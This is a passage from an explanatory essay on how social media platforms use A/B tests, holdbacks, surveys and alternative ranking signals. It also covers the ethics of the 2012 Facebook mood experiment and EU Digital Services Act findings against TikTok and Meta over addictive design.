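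Long holdbacks at Pandora revealed drops in listening that a short test would have missed. Google's work on ads blindness separated learned effects like these from immediate ones. Cunningham and colleagues say that platforms commonly set teams goals for 6 to 12 months and measure progress by comparing users who received the team's launches with users who did not. These comparisons usually cover views, daily users and content quality, so they can miss a loss of trust.

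Holdbacks can also produce evidence in favour of ranking. Twitter kept some users on a chronological feed from 2016, and a 2022 paper found that they saw about 38% fewer posts a day than users with the ranked feed. The rate of "marginally abusive" posts among those they saw was about 8% higher. Twitter ranked posts by measures of quality as well as predicted engagement, which may explain why the ranked feed had a lower rate of abusive posts.

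For sign-ups and prices, a company can check whether people understood what they agreed to. In the earlier music service example, the vague "Continue" button produced a higher sign-up rate than the clear one (4.8% against 4.2%). Suppose the service asked 500 new subscribers from each page whether they had meant to subscribe. About 5% from the clear page would say no, compared with 19% from the vague page. This gap is seven standard errors, so 500 answers from each page are enough to detect it. The vague button's apparent gain disappears when only people who subscribed on purpose are counted (3.9%, against 4.0% for the clear button).

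The same approach works for prices. A ticket site could ask some buyers, just before checkout, what they expect to pay in total. But a company could game this check by making the fact it asks about prominent and hiding the rest. The question may also prompt people to look more carefully, so the company should ask only a small random sample and leave those people out of its sales figures.

An ordinary A/B test does not measure effects on creators and non-users, so studying them requires different experiments. Satisfaction surveys can also miss these effects. In a 2018 holdback test, Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" ranking increased the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5%. A survey of 100,000 people after six months found no difference in well-being. A company with guardrails on both measures would have approved the change, even though publishers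 and political parties said it pushed them towards outrage.

*Using Ego-Clusters to Measure Network Effects at LinkedIn* (2019) describes one way to measure such effects. LinkedIn gave the new version of a product to the contacts of some members and the old version to the contacts of others, then compared how the chosen members behaved. A social network could use this design to see whether people write angrier posts when their audience has a new feed. It would not work for a newspaper with millions of readers, because they would be spread across both versions. To measure effects on non-users, a company could launch a feature in only some towns and ask people there, whether or not they use the service, how much they would pay for the feature not to exist.

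### What platforms learned from other signals

Platforms can also rank content using information other than engagement. Cunningham and colleagues brought together 18 people, including staff from seven large platforms, to discuss the alternatives. They found strong evidence that ranking by predicted engagement keeps people coming back, and that adding other signals can increase retention further. Two Pinterest employees quoted in MediaPost's *Pinterest Shares Ranking Secrets* warn that optimising "purely for user engagement" can bring up low-quality or harmful content.

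Quality scores rate a post on traits such as how informative or toxic it is, regardless of who is viewing it. Many participants had found that posts with higher predicted engagement tended to be lower quality, especially posts about politics and health. Most platforms nevertheless give quality substantial weight, and participants generally believed that using many kinds of quality score increases retention. The tests at Facebook and YouTube support this belief, since better content eventually increased use. But platforms have other reasons to value quality, such as pleasing advertisers and regulators, so their choices do not prove that it increases retention.

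Ranking systems can also judge quality by who engages. A 2020 Facebook study found that comments that engaged a politically mixed audience tended to be much better than those that appealed to one side. Ranking systems that use this pattern are called "bridging-based". The Knight-Georgetown Institute gives the example of Sparkable, a non-profit social network that promotes posts rated highly by people who have previously disagreed.

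Platforms can also ask a sample of users about individual posts, then train a model to predict how everyone else would answer. When Facebook used predicted answers to a "worth your time" question to rank political posts, views of misinformation fell by 12% in a 15-day test. At one platform, such predictions correlated only weakly with people's real answers, at about 0.2. This makes them unreliable for any single post, but choosing posts whose predictions are two standard deviations above average would still raise the real ratings by about 0.4 standard deviations.

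Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used such surveys, but the Knight-Georgetown Institute describes their use as "far from pervasive". The workshop was about alternatives to engagement, so the companies that sent staff were probably more interested in those alternatives than most. Several platforms said that at least one of their survey models was correlated with long-term retention, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence for this.

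Survey answers depend heavily on the question. People respond differently when asked whether a post makes *them* angry than when asked whether it would make *people* angry. On five-point scales, nearly everyone chooses four or five. Narrow questions can detect effects that broad ones miss. When Instagram hid the number of likes, reports of negative social comparison fell by 2%, but general well-being did not change.

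### Why user controls do less than they seem to

Letting users adjust their own feeds appears to avoid these problems, but on most platforms no more than a few per cent use any control other than following accounts. Only 0.72% of Instagram users hid like counts when they had to choose to do so, while 35%, nearly fifty times the share, left them hidden when that was the default. A company therefore can't show that its users want the existing design just by pointing to its settings page.

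Controls can still improve ranking for people who never use them. Facebook trained a model on lightweight negative feedback, such as clicks on the X in the corner of a post. When Facebook used the model in ranking, the share of "viral inflammatory content" fell by 8 to 10%, and scores on the "worth your time" survey rose by 3.3%.

TikTok lets people mark a video "Not Interested". In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works by running automated accounts that watched videos about cooking, fitness or sports betting. They copied each account's viewing history to several new accounts so they could try different responses from the same starting point. Some copies skipped further videos on the topic, while others marked them "Not Interested".

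Both responses reduced the number of videos on the topic, and the button usually worked better. But TikTok puts the button in the "Share" menu or behind a long press, where many people may never find it. When accounts started watching the topic again, it often dominated their feeds, though less so for betting. This can be reasonable if a person's interests have changed. But for someone trying to stop gambling who watches one video in a weak moment, it could undo weeks of effort. Watching a video gives TikTok the same signal in both cases, so it would need to ask the user or use the earlier request to tell them apart.

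### Feeds ranked by users' chosen values

Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, gave users more direct control over their feeds. They used the same 19 basic values as the study of X's replies. A language model identified the values in each post, and the system scored the post by how much the user wanted to see those values. In the first experiment, with 141 people, a questionnaire set these preferences. In the second, with 250 people, participants adjusted them directly and watched the feed change.

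Participants then saw two versions of their own X feed, without labels, and tried to pick the one ranked by their values. They could tell the two apart, although this became harder as they combined more values. Across 188 feeds, the values-based order had an average rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.06 with X's own. For a random pair of posts, the two rankings put the same post first 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

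The experiments show that such a feed is technically possible and that people recognise the result, but not that people would be better off with it after six months or would keep using it. People might also choose values they admire and then find the feed dull.

A second experiment from the same 2026 conference measured what people believed after reading. According to University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs*, Jason Burton and colleagues first had 500 Americans, half liberal and half conservative, vote on 72 short posts about six topics. They then asked another 1,000 people for their views on those topics, showed them feeds of three posts and asked again. Each person saw one of five kinds of feed:

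- posts chosen at random;
- posts with the most engagement of any kind;
- posts approved by the person's own political side;
- posts approved by both sides;
- posts expected to make the group's judgements more accurate.

People who saw posts approved by their own side ended up with more polarised and less accurate beliefs than any other group. Posts approved by both sides sometimes increased agreement, and the feed designed for accuracy improved factual judgements compared with random or engagement-based ranking.

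People rated the feed that misled them most as more insightful, so a company that replaced clicks with a survey question about insight would have kept that feed. The experiment was brief and used only three posts at a time, so it shows the direction of the immediate effect, but not the effect of months of scrolling. Stray and colleagues tested alternative rankings over a longer period on real platforms and found small effects.

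### Gaming and the choice of values

Any signal that replaces engagement can be gamed once people know that it affects their reach. Users already report posts they dislike to bury them, and groups coordinate to do this. Some platforms respond by capping the influence of such signals or giving each user a trust score. Random surveys are harder to manipulate because the organisers of a campaign cannot choose who gets the question, but publishers can still learn to write posts that seem worthwhile.

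Critics also object that someone must decide what counts as quality or a good value. Former Facebook employees have said that the company chose its "good for the world" question because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation. The survey therefore appeared to reflect users' judgement, although the company had already decided what answer it wanted. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge that a platform or a government could use value-based ranking to force its values on people.

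The objection applies to ranking by engagement as well. When X gives a reply ten times the weight of a like, it is choosing what people see in a way that suits some values better than others. Users can hold a company to account more easily if it publishes its choices and lets them switch to a different ranking. Value-based ranking is therefore most defensible when users set the values themselves, though on present evidence only a few per cent would.

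### When the experiment itself is the problem

For one week in January 2012, Facebook hid some emotional posts from the feeds of 689,003 people to see whether their mood would change. Some saw fewer positive posts and others fewer negative ones. Adam Kramer, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock published the results in 2014 as *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*. People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own posts. The largest effect was 0.02 standard deviations.

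The paper caused an outcry. Facebook had not asked participants for permission, relying instead on its general terms of use. The journal later published an expression of concern that participants had not given informed consent or had a chance to opt out, but noted that a private company did not have to follow the US government's rules for research on people. Critics also said the participants could have included people with depression.

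Facebook's defenders replied that the company changed everyone's feed all the time without consent, and that testing whether sad posts make people sad is better than not knowing. This is a good argument for measuring a feed's effects, but a weaker defence of this experiment, because the researchers were testing whether they could worsen some people's mood and offered those people nothing in return.

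Some of the public's discomfort may have been with experimentation itself. In *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (2019), Michelle Meyer and colleagues ran 16 studies with 5,873 people. In one scenario, a hospital director wants doctors to follow safety steps and can print the steps on their badges or on posters. People mostly accepted either policy for all patients, but were more likely to object if the director assigned patients at random to learn which policy saved more lives.

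Robert Mislavsky and colleagues pointed out that an experiment could get a lower average rating than either policy it compares, even if nobody dislikes experiments. Suppose half of people rate badges at 5 and posters at 3, and the other half do the reverse. Each policy averages 4, but the experiment averages 3 if everyone rates it by the policy they like less. In 2020 Patrick Heck and colleagues, including Meyer, asked the same people about both policies and the experiment, and still found many who objected only to the experiment.

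Random assignment alone is therefore a poor reason to stop a test. A company that gives an untested design to everyone exposes more people to a possible mistake and learns less from it. But the hospital example depends on the director not knowing which policy is better. Doctors call this uncertainty "equipoise", and it is usually a condition for withholding a treatment from patients in a trial.

A company that withholds an untested new button from some users is in equipoise, because it doesn't know whether they are better off with the button or without it. TikTok was not in equipoise, or at least not fully, when it withheld its safeguard against runs of potentially harmful videos. It may still have been unsure whether the safeguard worked, and an ineffective safety feature can create false confidence. That uncertainty can justify withholding a safeguard if the company measures safety, excludes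 children, keeps the group without the safeguard small, and ends the test as soon as it knows whether the safeguard works.

A stopping rule can prevent a good deal of harm. Suppose a safeguard cuts serious incidents from 20 to 15 per 100,000 users a year, and a company withholds it from 1.5 million people as a holdback group. Over a full year, that group would suffer about 75 incidents that the safeguard would have prevented. After six months, the gap would be about 37 incidents, or three standard errors. The company would see this gap only if it measured incidents and not just daily use. If it had also planned to check the results at six months, it could then give everyone the safeguard and avoid the other half of the harm.

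### EU action on addictive design

In February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's design breached the EU's Digital Services Act. The Commission said that infinite scroll, which keeps "rewarding" people with new videos, can put them into "autopilot mode" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless". The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide turnover.

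A similar finding against Instagram and Facebook followed on 10 July (Euronews, *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features*, 2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *EU: Meta's autoplay and infinite scroll breach the DSA*, puts the possible fine at up to $12 billion and says the Commission is "ordering" Meta to disable autoplay and infinite scroll. However, the Commission is only setting out its case at this stage, and Meta can reply before any final decision.

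On 6 November, the European Commission made another preliminary finding against TikTok, this time about how it ranks videos. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* explains that the more someone interacts with a type of video, the more of it the feed recommends, which can be harmful when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. The Commission faults TikTok's assessment of this risk and its response to it. Loupia (2026), in *C’est quoi ces « rabbit holes » dans lesquels TikTok enferme ses utilisateurs*, reports that people may keep getting videos about weight loss even after pressing "Not interested". Kaplan and colleagues' audit suggests that the button helps, but that its effect may not last.

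In *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?*, Dittmer (2026) welcomes the EU's action but argues for binding design rules instead of quick fixes. She draws on Amnesty International research that found TikTok's feed could lead children who watched videos about mental health towards depressive and suicidal content.

Rules about particular features are limited because a company that removes infinite scroll but still launches whatever raises time spent may find a substitute through testing that no rule covers. The Digital Services Act gives regulators a way to examine launch decisions, because it requires the largest platforms to assess serious risks every year and before they introduce features likely to affect those risks critically. Regulators could ask for the A/B tests behind a feature, including results for minors and heavy users. A company could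 also test the Commission's claim about infinite scroll by giving some users a "load more" button instead and asking both groups after a few months which design they would choose.

### Questions to ask of a programme

A regulator, a journalist or a company's own staff could begin with these questions:

| Question | Answer that should cause concern |
|---|---|
| Could the decision metric rise while users are worse off? | Yes, and nothing else counts |
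| Who can block a launch that raises the metric? | Only the team that benefits from it |
| Was the test large enough to show harm to a small group? | The team looked only at the average |
| How long do holdbacks last, and what do they measure? | A few weeks, and only use |
| Do customers know what they agreed to and what it costs? | Nobody has asked them |
| What happens to creators and non-users? | The test covers only its own participants |
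| What does the company believe about the version it is withholding? | That it protects people |
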